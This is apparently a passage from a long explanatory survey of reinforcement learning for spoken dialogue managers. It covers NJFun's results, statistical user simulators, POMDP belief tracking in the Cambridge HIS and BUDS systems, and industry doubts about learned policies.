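| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | .71 |
| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | .58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | .55 |

Task completion rose from 52 to 64 per cent, a sizeable gain that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual .05 level. The improvement in the partial-credit score, which counts the correct details and gives −1 if any detail is wrong, was significant at that level.

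With the learned policy, completion of the first two errands fell from 66 to 55 per cent, a drop that could easily be chance, while completion of the last four rose from 46 to 69 per cent (p < .001). Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited people who had already had some practice, since most training calls came from such people. But everyone did the errands in the same order, so the effect of practice can't be separated from differences between the errands. Training callers did much worse on the later errands despite having had more practice, so those errands were probably harder, and the learned policy may simply have been better at hard errands.

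### How much of the gain came from learning

The training version chose at random, so it is as weak a baseline as the one for ELVIS. The group had no hand-designed NJFun to compare with and couldn't agree on what the best one would have been. So they went back to the training calls and treated each call as a trial of a given policy if the random choices matched that policy at every step.

The twelve training calls that matched the learned policy averaged 0.67. Five standard policies, each matched by between 5 and 15 calls, all scored lower, four of them by margins at or near significance. The fifth, which always left the initiative to the caller and always confirmed, averaged 0.27, and its margin was not near significance.

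This comparison is biased towards the learned policy, because the group computed that policy from the same 311 calls, including the 12 that matched it. With new callers, a fairer test, the learned policy scored 0.274, practically the same as the best standard policy. Eleven calls are far too few to show that the two are equally good, but a designer who picked that simple rule might have done just as well.

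The model also overestimated the learned policy. It gave the policy a value of 0.534, which corresponds to completing 77 per cent of errands, but the actual rate was 64 per cent. Chance and a different group of callers may explain part of the gap. Some overestimation is expected, though, because taking the higher of two noisy estimates 42 times tends to select actions that did well in training by chance.

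Singh and colleagues tested how well the model predicted reward. They drew 1,000 policies at random and compared the model's value for each with the average reward of the matching calls. The correlation was 0.31, and 0.50 for policies with more than ten matching calls. The model's values and the averages came from the same calls, so some agreement was built in. But most averages covered so few calls that even a perfect model's values would have correlated with them only loosely.

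### Why callers didn't rate it higher

None of the five ratings changed significantly. In *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, Litman, Kearns and colleagues also added up the four ratings given on a 5-point scale, and the total went from 13.38 to 13.29 out of 20 (p = .86). The only visible change was that callers to the learned version gave fewer very good and very bad ratings. This pattern held across all five ratings, and the group had no firm explanation for it.

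With 21 test callers, the study may have been too small to detect a modest rise in satisfaction. No caller used both versions, so none could compare them. Training callers had also read that NJFun might change its behaviour, even within a call, which may have made them more forgiving.

A second possible explanation is that the reward counted only completed errands. Unlike the 20-minus-turns reward, it didn't penalize turns, so another question was worth asking if it improved the chance of success at all. A caller who gets the right winery after two extra questions has completed the errand but may not have enjoyed the call more. The group didn't report whether calls got longer, so this is a guess.

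Callers' judgments of success also differed from the logged results. If NJFun missed the time of day and read out every winery near Lambertville, the call would be logged as a failure, but the caller may have found a winery that opens in the morning and be content. Some of the gain in exact completion could come from fixing errors like this, which callers would hardly notice.

Whichever explanation is right, task completion rose by 12 percentage points without any measurable rise in caller satisfaction. Developers who train on task success because it correlates with satisfaction can't assume that raising one will raise the other. The correlation across calls partly reflects factors such as how clearly a caller speaks, which the system can't change through its choices of initiative or confirmation.

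### An objective reward from the group behind PARADISE

Walker and Litman had both worked on PARADISE, which would have supplied a reward based on predicted satisfaction, but Singh and colleagues mention such a learned reward only as future work. They wrote that a reward should be easy to measure on any call. Task completion was easy to measure because the group had assigned the errands, and a program could label all 311 calls from the logs. A PARADISE function would first have had to be fitted to ratings of NJFun itself, and errors in its weights would have carried over into a small dataset. However, task completion, like other objective measures of success, works as a reward only in an experiment, where the tasks are known.

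Singh, Kearns and the same two colleagues had already tried rewards based on callers' opinions in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, which estimated MDPs from 146 logged calls to the train timetable agent TOOT and 227 to ELVIS. For TOOT, the reward was 1 if the caller would use the system again, 0 for "maybe" and −1 for no. Basing the reward on whether the caller believed the task was complete hardly changed the results, except that long calls counted less heavily against the system. In both TOOT and ELVIS, calls led by the system had a higher value than calls in which callers could take the initiative. NJFun, trained on task completion, instead learned to open by letting callers take the initiative. The difference might come from the reward, but the three systems also had different tasks and prompts.

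The group computed a second policy using partial credit as the reward and found it nearly identical to the first. This is weak evidence that the choice of reward doesn't matter, since both rewards count correct details. A better test would have been to compute a policy from the ratings and try it on new callers, but the group deployed only one learned policy. Litman and colleagues write that some rewards worked better than others, without saying which, and acknowledge that their method does not address how to choose one.

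### What a few hundred calls can support

The greeting was the best-tested decision in NJFun, with about 155 calls for each of its two options. If the completion rate is around 50 per cent, two groups of that size have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. For a state that callers reached ten times, with five calls for each option, the gap would have to be about 60 points. Eight of the 42 choice states had fewer than ten visits, all of them near the end of the call. Value iteration helps a little because it pools calls that reach the same later state by different routes. This is sound only if the seven features capture everything that matters about the earlier part of the call.

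NJFun's state leaves out some relevant information, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it omits the average recognition score so far and reduces all earlier trouble to a single yes-or-no feature. Adding one more such feature could nearly double the number of states and halve the number of calls available for learning each decision. The designers therefore had to choose the features by hand, without a general method. Larger states needed many more calls than employees could make, so other researchers turned to simulated callers.

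## Simulated users and the policies trained on them

NJFun needed only a few hundred calls because its designers had kept the number of states small, but other tasks are harder to simplify. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, examines a flight booking task with four details to fill in: two cities, a date and a time. Each detail can be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 81 states. In one turn the system can ask for each detail, confirm it in either of two ways or leave it out, and it can also hang up, which gives 256 moves. Before any rules reduce the number, a learner has 20,736 combinations of state and move to try, and it has to try them repeatedly because callers vary.

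Training a dialogue policy typically takes about 10,000 conversations, but collections recorded with real users typically contain only about 1,000, according to Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007). Logs also contain no evidence about moves the system never made. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues note in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning* (2006) that designers who later want to describe the state differently also have to rework the recordings.

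The alternative is a user simulator, a program that plays the caller. Developers fit it to a small collection of real dialogues so that its replies resemble those of the callers. The dialogue manager then trains with it for as many conversations as needed, including conversations unlike any in the recordings. Most simulators of the period exchanged only the meaning of each turn, without speech or wording, so "I want to go to London" became "destination: London".

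### Predicting the next reply

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulator of this kind in 1997. It is a bigram model, which means that it picks the caller's reply by looking only at the system's last move:

P(reply | system's last move)

Developers can estimate these probabilities by counting which user replies followed each system move in recorded calls. The model works for any task, but it has no memory, so it can give New York as the departure city and, one question later, as the destination.

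Levin's group then restricted the model to sensible replies. If the system asks for the departure city, the developers need to know only how likely the caller is to give it and how likely they are to add other details. The replies can still be inconsistent over a whole call. Scheffler and Young fixed that around 2000 by giving the simulated caller a goal, such as a particular film at a particular time, and mapping out every path the call could take. At some branches the simulator chooses at random, and at others it follows the goal. This keeps the caller consistent, but the designers need a new map for each task.

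Olivier Pietquin's 2004 thesis avoided the maps by making the probabilities in Levin's model depend on the caller's goal. His simulator also counted how often the caller had already given each detail, and the chance of hanging up could depend on that count, which crudely modeled a caller losing patience. Pietquin chose the numbers by common sense.

### How simulated callers differed from real ones

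Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models to data from 697 recorded dialogues between real people and four travel-booking systems. They held out a tenth of the dialogues for testing, gave the simulators each system turn from these, and compared the simulators' replies with those of the real callers.

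| Simulator | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8 | 21.7 |
| Levin | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Pietquin | 40.2 | 33.4 |

Precision is the share of simulated actions that the real caller also took, and recall is the share of the real caller's actions that the simulator reproduced. Even the best simulator had a recall of only a third. Some of the misses are harmless, since two people can answer the same question differently and the test accepts only the real caller's answer.

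The group therefore also generated 150 dialogues with each simulator and compared their statistics with those of the real calls. The bigram caller was so unhelpful that calls ended without a booking. Calls with Pietquin's model averaged within two turns of the real length, but their lengths varied too little, with too few very long calls. All three simulators produced too few utterances that the system couldn't interpret. The Levin and Pietquin callers got their flights more often than real people did, but took longer. One explanation the group offers is that real callers hang up when a call isn't making progress.

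Simple statistics could distinguish simulated dialogues from real ones. The four original dialogue managers weren't available, so the simulators talked to a new one built to resemble their average, which may explain some of the difference. For training, the kind of error a simulator makes matters more than the total error. Simulated callers who are patient and rarely misunderstood make a long-winded or risky policy look better than it is.

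### Policies fitted to their simulator

In the flight-booking study, Schatzmann and colleagues trained one policy on each of the same three simulators, using 100,000 practice conversations and the usual reward of 20 for success minus 1 per system action. They scored the results on a separate scale, with 25 points for each detail filled, 25 more for each detail confirmed, and minus 1 per action. The policy trained on the bigram simulator averaged 129.9 on that simulator, while the best of the four hand-written systems had averaged 108.2 with real callers. Researchers at the time usually ended their evaluation with this kind of comparison and reported that learning had beaten hand design.

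On Pietquin's simulator the same policy scored 62.9 because of how it had learned to confirm details in training. A system can confirm a detail implicitly by working it into the next question, but the bigram policy often confirmed implicitly without asking anything. In the recordings, callers had replied to turns that contained an implicit confirmation, perhaps because those turns also contained a question, so the bigram simulator replied too. Pietquin's simulated caller mostly stays silent if the detail is right, so the policy could spend several turns waiting for an answer and lose a point each time.

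The policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin simulators still performed well on the bigram simulator, and Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that a policy learned from a good simulator carries over to others. But none of the three simulators modelled a caller's difficulty with several questions at once, and testing on a second simulator doesn't catch a mistake that both share. Every learned policy opened by asking for all four details together. On average, the learned policies requested more than 90 per cent of the unknown details in each state, compared with 24 to 43 per cent for the hand-written systems. Real callers would probably hang up or give answers that the recogniser garbled.

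The group also tested the policies without a simulator. They scored 643 recorded dialogues by how closely the system's choices matched each learned policy, then checked whether the closer matches went better. The correlations were 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin's and 0.16 for the bigram one. They dismissed the last figure as not significant because it was below 0.195, but that is the threshold for about 100 dialogues. For 643 dialogues the threshold is about 0.08, so all three correlations are significant, though weak. The test is also of little use for judging the strategy of asking four questions at once, because no system in the recordings did that.

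Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, varied the simulated callers and the recognition errors instead of the type of simulator. The cooperative caller chose replies with probabilities estimated from recorded calls. The uncooperative caller was equally likely to make any reply or none. The reward was the percentage chance that the results contained what the caller wanted, minus a penalty for each turn, which was 5 points in the runs below. In the table, each column is a policy and each row is a test.

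| Tested on | Trained on cooperative, low noise | Trained on cooperative, high noise | Trained on uncooperative, low noise | Trained on uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 74.72 | 54.86 | 54.48 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.64 | 50.08 | 21.07 | 25.36 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.67 | 27.84 | 37.62 | 39.37 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 9.99 | 14.40 | 8.93 | 10.22 |

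The drop from 73.66 to 9.99 in the first column mostly reflects the difficulty of helping uncooperative callers on a noisy line, rather than a failure of transfer. Even the policy trained for exactly those conditions scored only 10.22. Comparing scores within a row shows the effect of training on the wrong callers. With cooperative callers and high noise, the policy trained on uncooperative callers in low noise scored 21.07, against 50.08 for the policy trained on the right callers.

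Lemon and Liu, whose experiments involved no human callers, recommend training with high noise when the real conditions are unknown. Their results support this, since noisier training did better in seven of the eight comparisons that keep the training caller the same, though never by more than 4.4 points. They also write that policies trained on uncooperative callers do well with cooperative ones, but in their table those policies scored about 20 points or more below the ones trained on cooperative callers.

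### A caller with a goal and an agenda

Developers starting on a new task have no recorded dialogues to fit a simulator to, and can't record any without a working system. In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues at Cambridge therefore designed a simulated caller simple enough that they could set its probabilities by hand.

The simulated caller has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints, which describe the place the caller wants, and requests, which are the facts the caller wants to learn about it. The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top. At the start of each call, the program draws a random goal from the system's database and builds the agenda by stacking a statement for each constraint and a question for each request on top of a goodbye.

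In each turn, the simulator takes a random number of items off the top of the stack and uses them as its reply. When the system responds, the simulator pushes one new item onto the stack for each item in the response, depending on the goal. For instance, if the system contradicts a constraint, the new item may be a denial or a correction. The simulator then removes duplicates and questions that already have answers.

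The system in the 2007 study covers restaurants, bars and hotels. In the paper's sample call, the caller wants a bar in the centre that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number. The stack holds seven items: three statements, three questions and the goodbye. After the system's greeting, n is 2, so the caller states two items, asking for a bar that serves beer and leaving the location for later.

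The system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about the price range in the same turn. The simulator puts a price range on the stack and, above it, the correction that the drink should be beer. The original goal didn't include a price range, so the simulator adds "cheap" to it. This time n is 1, so the caller gives only the correction. The system checks that the caller wants a bar serving beer, and the simulator puts a "yes" on top of the stack. Now n is 3, so the caller confirms, asks for something cheap and mentions the centre, which has been in the stack since the first turn.

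The system recommends Murphy's on Main Square. That answers the questions about name and address, so the simulator removes both, leaving only the phone number and the goodbye. The caller asks for the number, gets it and says goodbye, ending the call after five exchanges.

The stack gives the simulated caller a memory, which the bigram model lacked. The designers also made small values of n the most likely, so a system that asks four questions at once will usually not get four answers in one turn. This reduces the benefit the 2005 policies gained from asking everything together, although the simulation still doesn't model annoyance at being asked.

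### Who decides that the caller is satisfied

The call to Murphy's earns 20 points for success and loses 5 for its length. The program that plays the caller also stores the caller's goal, so it can check the result against that goal without asking anyone whether the call went well. Every simulated call has a known goal, as NJFun's test calls did, so success can always be measured with no extra effort.

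This reward uses no human reactions. Its designers defined a satisfied caller as one who quickly gets a matching venue, and Schatzmann and colleagues themselves call the reward arbitrary. When Walker fitted her satisfaction function for ELVIS, speech recognition had the largest weight. In the simulator, a caller who has to correct "wine" to "beer" loses a point for any extra turn but is otherwise as satisfied as one the system heard correctly the first time.

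Two years later, the group's *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) used a reward of 100 points for a matching venue with all the caller's questions answered, again minus 1 point per turn. A confirming question now increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point, compared with five under the older reward. A policy trained on the new reward should therefore ask such questions more often, even though the simulated callers are the same and no real callers were asked what they prefer.

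Simulations can still use people's ratings through a model that estimates dialogue quality, as those by Ultes and Rojas-Barahona did. But the simulated caller doesn't behave differently when the estimated quality falls, so it stays on the line and keeps answering even when it is treated badly.

Using a large language model to simulate the caller would remove the stack and the hand-set probabilities, and the replies would be varied, complete sentences. The developer would still define success by writing the goal, and a program could still check the outcome against it. The developer could also ask the model to rate the conversation, but that rating would only predict a person's rating, and checking the prediction would require ratings from people. The comparisons from 2005 would be just as necessary, because a policy trained with a model that politely answers every question, however many there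 are, would learn to ask too many.

### From simulated callers to people

Schatzmann and colleagues used their 2007 simulator to train a dialogue manager that tracked the probabilities of what the caller might want. It was trained on 60,000 simulated calls, and its average reward levelled off at about 14 points after some 25,000. Then 40 people, some not native speakers, made 160 calls to ask about places in a fictitious town. The system recommended a matching venue in 145 calls, or 90.6 per cent, despite a word error rate of 29.8 per cent. It took 5.59 turns on average to recommend a matching venue, with failed calls counted at full length.

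Under the training reward, those calls would be worth at most about 12.5 points each, so the loss in moving from simulated callers to people was modest. However, the trial stayed close to the simulator's assumptions, since the researchers assigned the goals and every task had a solution. It shows that a policy trained entirely on hand-set simulated callers can work for people, but not that it beats a hand-written policy, because the researchers reported no result for one under the same conditions.

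Schatzmann and Young made that comparison in a 2009 study. They first fitted the agenda model to 160 recorded calls from the earlier prototype, a step that *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* (2007) had already called for. Recordings don't show the caller's agenda, so their algorithm considers the stacks that could have produced each reply and adjusts the probabilities to make the recorded replies as likely as possible. To limit the number of probabilities to estimate, they sorted system moves into about 30 types and the caller's reactions into about 30 more, which leaves roughly 900.

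A policy trained on 150,000 simulated calls succeeded in 99.8 per cent of them by the end of training. In a trial with 36 people, the policy trained with the fitted simulator had higher task completion and satisfaction scores than a hand-written policy carefully tuned for the same reward. This baseline was stricter than NJFun's, and here satisfaction rose along with task completion. A reward based only on success and speed can evidently raise satisfaction in some systems.

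The simulator was fitted to 160 recordings of people using one system, which provide little evidence of how people would respond to moves that system never made. To make the fitting possible, Schatzmann and Young also assumed that callers may add a constraint but never give one up. A real caller who learns that the town has no cheap five-star hotel will often settle for a more expensive one or for fewer stars, and a policy trained on this simulator gets little practice with such callers. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues took a different approach to fitting in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (2010), estimating only certain random decisions in the simulator from real data.

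## The Cambridge dialogue managers that tracked uncertainty

The dialogue manager that the Cambridge group trained with simulated callers in 2007 had more to learn than NJFun. It chose its moves based on probabilities for what the caller might want, because speech recognisers make so many mistakes. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) report in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* that recognisers typically got 15 to 30 per cent of words wrong in cars and public places.

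Most systems acted on the recogniser's single most likely result. When that result was wrong, they needed complex repair strategies, as Keizer, Gašić and colleagues note in *Modelling User Behaviour in the HIS-POMDP Dialogue Manager*. Systems built on an MDP had the same weakness. If the recogniser ranked "museum" first and "winery" a close second, the system continued with "museum" and discarded "winery".

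### Updating a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the system cannot see. Roy, Pineau and Thrun were probably the first to apply it to spoken dialogue, in 2000. At each turn the system receives an observation, here the recogniser's output, which depends on the hidden state. The system keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each observation:

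b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the system's last action and o is the new observation. The sum is the probability of each state s′ before the system accounts for the new observation. P(o | s′, a) is the probability of that observation if s′ is the true state, and η scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a caller wants either Indian or Italian food, each equally likely at first, and won't change their mind. The recogniser gets the cuisine right 70 per cent of the time and otherwise returns the other one. It returns "Indian". Since the goal is fixed, the sum leaves the old probabilities unchanged, and the unscaled values are 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for Indian and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for Italian. Scaled to add up to 1, they become 0.70 and 0.30. The system asks again, and the recogniser returns "Indian" a second time. The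 values are now 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49 and 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09, which scale to about 0.84 and 0.16. If the second result had been "Italian", both values would have been 0.21 and the system would have returned to even odds.

The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If the recogniser mishears a particular accent the same way every time, a second "Indian" is much weaker evidence than the rise from 0.70 to 0.84 implies.

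The update can also use the recogniser's whole list of guesses. For example, the first list might give Italian 0.5, Indian 0.4 and Iranian 0.1, and the second Iranian 0.5, Indian 0.4 and Italian 0.1. If the scores are proportional to P(o | s′, a) and the three cuisines start out equally likely, Indian ends up with a probability of 0.62, although it came second on both lists. Repeating a request therefore helps the system identify it, provided that the right words keep appearing on the list.

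### Why the system has to plan

A POMDP policy chooses an action for each belief state. Williams, Poupart and Young describe its trade-off between asking for more information, which prolongs the call, and committing early, which risks acting on the wrong goal.

The restaurant example shows why this takes planning. Suppose that success earns 20 points, each turn loses 1, and the system's recommendation ends the call. If the system puts the probability that the caller wants Indian food at 0.70, recommending an Indian restaurant at once is worth 0.70 × 20 = 14 points. Asking once more and then recommending is worth only 13. The second hearing agrees with the first 58 per cent of the time, and the recommendation is then right in 84 per cent of cases. When the two hearings disagree, the system has to guess between two equally likely options. Its overall chance of success stays at 70 per cent,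 so the extra question only loses a point.

A system that looks further ahead can do better by asking again, then asking a third time only if the first two hearings disagree. It succeeds 78 per cent of the time and averages 1.42 extra turns and 14.3 points. The gain is small, but a system that considers only one question at a time would miss it.

### Too many states to count

The update is easy to calculate by hand with two cuisines. In a moderately sized real system, however, the states, actions and possible observations can each number more than 10¹⁰, according to Young and colleagues. For each new state, the update sums over all the old ones, so calculating it directly would take more than 10²⁰ steps every turn. Gašić and Young explain in *Effective Handling of Dialogue State* that there are so many states because each one has to include what the caller wants, what the caller has just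 said and the history of the call. Nine details with ten possible values each allow a billion different caller goals.

Finding the best policy is harder still, because it has to cover infinitely many beliefs. The Cambridge group therefore gave up on exact solutions and looked for approximations suited to conversation.

In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues group goals that the system has no reason to tell apart. Each group, called a partition, has one probability, shared equally among its goals. When "Indian" appears on the recogniser's list, the system splits a partition into goals that include Indian food and goals that don't. Cuisines that have not come up stay together, so the system doesn't have to calculate anything for them separately.

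The number of partitions still grows exponentially during the call, so the system has to merge some of them. An early method merged each unlikely partition with the one it was split from, but this could discard a likely value whose probability was spread over many small partitions. Gašić and Young instead summed each value's probability across all partitions and merged only the values that were unlikely overall.

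The Hidden Information State (HIS) model usually assumes that callers don't change their goals, so it treats any contradiction as a recognition error. In the two-cuisine example, if a caller switches to Italian after the system has heard "Indian" twice, the system must hear "Italian" three times before it favours the new request.

Thomson and Young (2010), in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*, broke the state into parts instead. Their system, BUDS, gave tourist information about a fictitious town with 47 venues. It kept separate probabilities for nine details, including the area, price range and type of food, and allowed for some chance that the caller had changed each one. It also modelled the most important dependencies between the details. For example, the type of food was relevant only if the caller wanted a restaurant. BUDS updated the linked probabilities with loopy belief propagation,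 an approximate method that was fast enough for a live call.

HIS can represent any connection between details, such as most of a town's restaurants being in the centre, but it covers only the possibilities that have come up in the conversation. BUDS covers every value of every detail but only a few of the connections between them.

### A small space for decisions

Both systems tracked the full belief state but made decisions based on a short summary of it. Typical summaries have 5 to 25 features, such as the probability of the most likely cuisine or the number of matching venues. The set of actions is also reduced. For example, "confirm the food" is a single summary action, and the system fills in the most likely food, since there is no point in confirming a less likely one.

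BUDS described each detail by the probabilities of its two most likely values, rounded to one of six reference points, with a seventh category for cases where the top value was below 0.5. The beliefs 0.84 and 0.16 from the restaurant example would round to 0.8 and 0.2. The policy then chose summary action m with probability

π(m | b) = exp(θ · φₘ(b)) / Σ exp(θ · φₘ′(b))

where φₘ(b) is the list of features relevant to that action, θ is the list of weights and the sum covers all the available actions. Learning adjusts θ to raise the expected reward. Thomson and Young did this over 250,000 conversations with the agenda-based simulator.

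Systems that needed that much practice could not learn from people. Gasic, Jurcicek and colleagues tried to learn more from each conversation in *Gaussian Processes for Fast Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Managers*. Their method, GP-SARSA, did best among the learners in Casanueva's later benchmark. It assumes that similar beliefs and actions have similar values. The designer chooses a function, the kernel, that measures how similar two situations are. If the system has often confirmed a cuisine at a probability of 0.70, it can predict the value of confirming at 0.72 without trying it.

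After each turn, GP-SARSA compares its estimate for the previous belief and action with the reward it received plus the estimated value of the next belief and action, then corrects its estimates for that situation and similar ones. It also keeps a variance for every estimate, which is small where it has a lot of experience and large where it has little. It can therefore explore where it is most uncertain, instead of trying random moves as an ordinary learner does. Young and colleagues report that the method learned faster than standard algorithms and that the group used it to train a policy directly with people, which led to the later work on learning from live callers' ratings.

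### Trials against simpler managers

The group's 2007 trial with people had no hand-written policy for comparison. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2008) tested HIS against an MDP manager in noise and found that the trained HIS policy did significantly better with human users. *The Hidden Information State model* (2010) describes the system more fully.

Thomson and Young's trial is more informative because it separated the effect of tracking probabilities from the effect of learning a policy. They compared four managers, two using BUDS and two using an MDP that recorded each detail only as unknown, known or confirmed. Each pair had one hand-written policy and one learned policy. Another researcher had put considerable effort into making the MDP managers competitive.

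The hand-written BUDS policy accepted a detail when the probability of its most likely value was above 0.8, asked for confirmation between 0.5 and 0.8, offered a choice of the two most likely values between 0.4 and 0.5, and asked for the detail again below 0.4. It would have asked the caller who wanted Indian food to confirm the cuisine after one hearing, at 0.70, but not after two, at 0.84.

In simulation, with 5,000 conversations for each result, all the managers did equally well when there were few errors. As errors increased, the BUDS managers outperformed the others, and the learned policy did better than the hand-written one. BUDS also beat the MDP managers when it received only the recogniser's top guess, though by less than with the full list. Part of the benefit therefore came from adding up evidence over several turns.

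Then 36 people who had never taken part in dialogue experiments tried all four managers at three levels of background noise, making 108 calls to each manager. The last column below is derived from the paper's scoring rule, which gives 20 points for a success and subtracts one for each turn.

| Manager | Successful by the records | Successful by the caller's account | Score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
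| BUDS, hand-written policy | 84% | 84% | 11.83 | about 5.0 |
| BUDS, learned policy | 75% | 88% | 8.89 | about 6.1 |
| MDP, hand-written policy | 65% | 78% | 7.10 | about 5.9 |
| MDP, learned policy | 66% | 81% | 6.97 | about 6.2 |

Tracking probabilities clearly helped. With hand-written policies, BUDS's success rate was 19 percentage points higher than the MDP manager's, a difference of about three standard errors. There were too few calls at each noise level to show which levels the advantage came from.

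The learned policies are harder to defend. The learned BUDS policy did best in simulation, but with people it succeeded less often than the hand-written policy and took about a turn longer. Callers still believed that it succeeded slightly more often than the hand-written one. Thomson and Young found in the transcripts that it sometimes recommended a venue before it had all the caller's requirements. The simulated caller always objected if a requirement was missing, so in training an early recommendation was a quick way to find out what else the caller wanted. Some real callers accepted the venue and hung up satisfied, although it didn't meet the requirements on their task sheet.

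This would matter less if the caller's opinion were the right measure, and Thomson and Young suggest that the training reward was closer to that opinion than to the objective measure. But the simulated reward was checked against a complete goal that the simulated caller kept insisting on, so it didn't measure anybody's opinion. Forgetting a requirement has no consequences in a laboratory, but someone who needs a hotel near the station may notice the mistake on arrival.

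In the 2010 Spoken Dialogue Challenge, Carnegie Mellon University let other teams' systems take real calls to its automated bus information line for Pittsburgh, which ran outside office hours. Thomson, Yu and colleagues report in *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge* that, in preliminary tests, the Cambridge system's success rate was 24.5 per cent higher than that of Let's Go, the university's own system. On the live line, the two POMDP systems in the challenge did better than Let's Go when speech recognition was poor. Let's Go was slightly better at low error rates, which Young and colleagues attribute in their review to its long period of refinement. They also write in the review that the POMDP systems consistently did better, which their own results don't quite support. Because the callers had real needs rather than assigned tasks, these calls are better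 evidence than laboratory trials that tracking probabilities helps when recognition is noisy, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from learning the policy.

### The case against learned policies in products

Commercial developers had been building telephone systems with hand-drawn call flows, which chart each prompt and the possible replies to it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems: Comparing Strengths and Weaknesses for Practical Deployment*, Paek (2006) of Microsoft Research considered whether they should switch to reinforcement learning. Paek thought it offered the best hope of automating dialogue management but was probably not ready for products.

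Paek's main objection was that learned policies gave developers less control. If a customer complains that the system did something odd after a particular series of exchanges, the developer of a call flow can find the relevant rule and change it. In a learned policy, every choice depends on estimates of what will follow, so changing one action several turns into a call may mean changing the reward, the state or the discount factor, which may alter the system's behaviour elsewhere. Adding a new variable to the state means learning the whole policy again. He pointed out that developers already preferred hand-written grammars to statistical language models for speech recognition because they could predict the effect of a change.

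He also doubted much of the evidence in favour of learning. He called it "essentially cheating" to test a policy on the simulated user that trained it, and thought it unfair to compare a learned policy with a hand-written one that nobody had tuned for the same reward. Four years later, Thomson and Young's simulated comparison used the same simulator for training and testing, and the learned policy's lead disappeared when real people called the system. Paek also noted that nobody had tested long-range planning against systems that just chose the best next move. He suggested that such systems might deal better with callers who become frustrated without warning.

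*Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (Paek and Pieraccini, 2008) took up the same question and looked more closely at how industry designed its systems. Liisa Vaht's student slides on the article list measures that companies used, including return on investment and the automation rate, which is the share of calls that need no human agent. Both measures differ from a reward of 20 points minus the number of turns.

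### Learning inside the designer's limits

Jason Williams, who worked at AT&T and elsewhere on making POMDPs usable, answered the objection about control with a design he described in 2008. A conventional hand-written controller runs alongside the POMDP. At each turn the controller nominates the allowed actions, and the POMDP picks the best of them. A bank can therefore require its system to collect a password before transferring money, and learning cannot override that rule. If a customer complains about an action, the developer can remove it from the list for that situation without understanding the reward. A patent, *System and method for generating manually designed and automatically optimized spoken dialog systems*, covers the same arrangement, with business rules built into the nominated actions and prompts written for each context.

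NJFun's designers had used a simpler version of this idea when they ruled out foolish moves in advance, and Williams's design extended it to systems that track probabilities. Restricting the options also makes learning faster, because the system doesn't spend practice on actions like greeting the caller in the middle of a conversation. But someone has to write the rules, and the rules may exclude the best action. Some of Paek's objections also still apply, since a policy that picks among permitted actions can still be hard to predict, and someone still has to set the reward.

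Other proposals offered companies a gradual transition. In a 2010 report, CLASSiC, a European research project on dialogue systems, described a way to upgrade existing managers to POMDPs. Its 2011 report covered both learning techniques for industrial systems and the Cambridge work on GP-SARSA. Young presented HIS as an evolutionary path from existing systems.

Industry adopted little of this at the time. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, wrote that POMDPs had proved useful on "toy" systems but that applying them directly to real ones caused problems. In 2013, he and his Cambridge co-authors judged that commercial deployment was "probably still some way off". They had working prototypes for tourist information, car navigation, appointment booking and troubleshooting, among other uses, but companies still relied mainly on call flows. Research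 on tracking continued separately from research on policies. In the Dialog State Tracking Challenge, teams competed to estimate the caller's goal from the same recordings, and Henderson, Thomson and Young entered a neural network trained to do this.

### The reward was still a guess

Paek's other main complaint was that developers almost always set the reward by intuition, although small changes to it could alter the behaviour of the whole system. A developer with no background in optimisation would probably accept the default values and then be puzzled by the result. A fixed reward might not suit every caller either. Paek gave the example of an airline phone system that penalises every turn, which suits someone who wants to buy a ticket. If the caller turns out to be comparing holiday prices, the system might do better to reward a longer conversation.

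Young and colleagues defended the usual reward by citing PARADISE, in which they said success and length were usually the most important predictors of satisfaction. This supports rewarding success and penalising length, but it doesn't justify a ratio of 20 to 1. The finding also doesn't hold for every system, since Walker's function for ELVIS left length out.

An alternative was to ask callers whether they got everything they asked for. Young and colleagues doubted the answers, because many people say yes just to be polite and others say no because they expected far too much. They concluded that much of the experience so far suggested that learning from real users would not be truly effective until biometric technology could accurately measure their emotional state.

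## A Cambridge restaurant guide that learned its reward from callers (2016)

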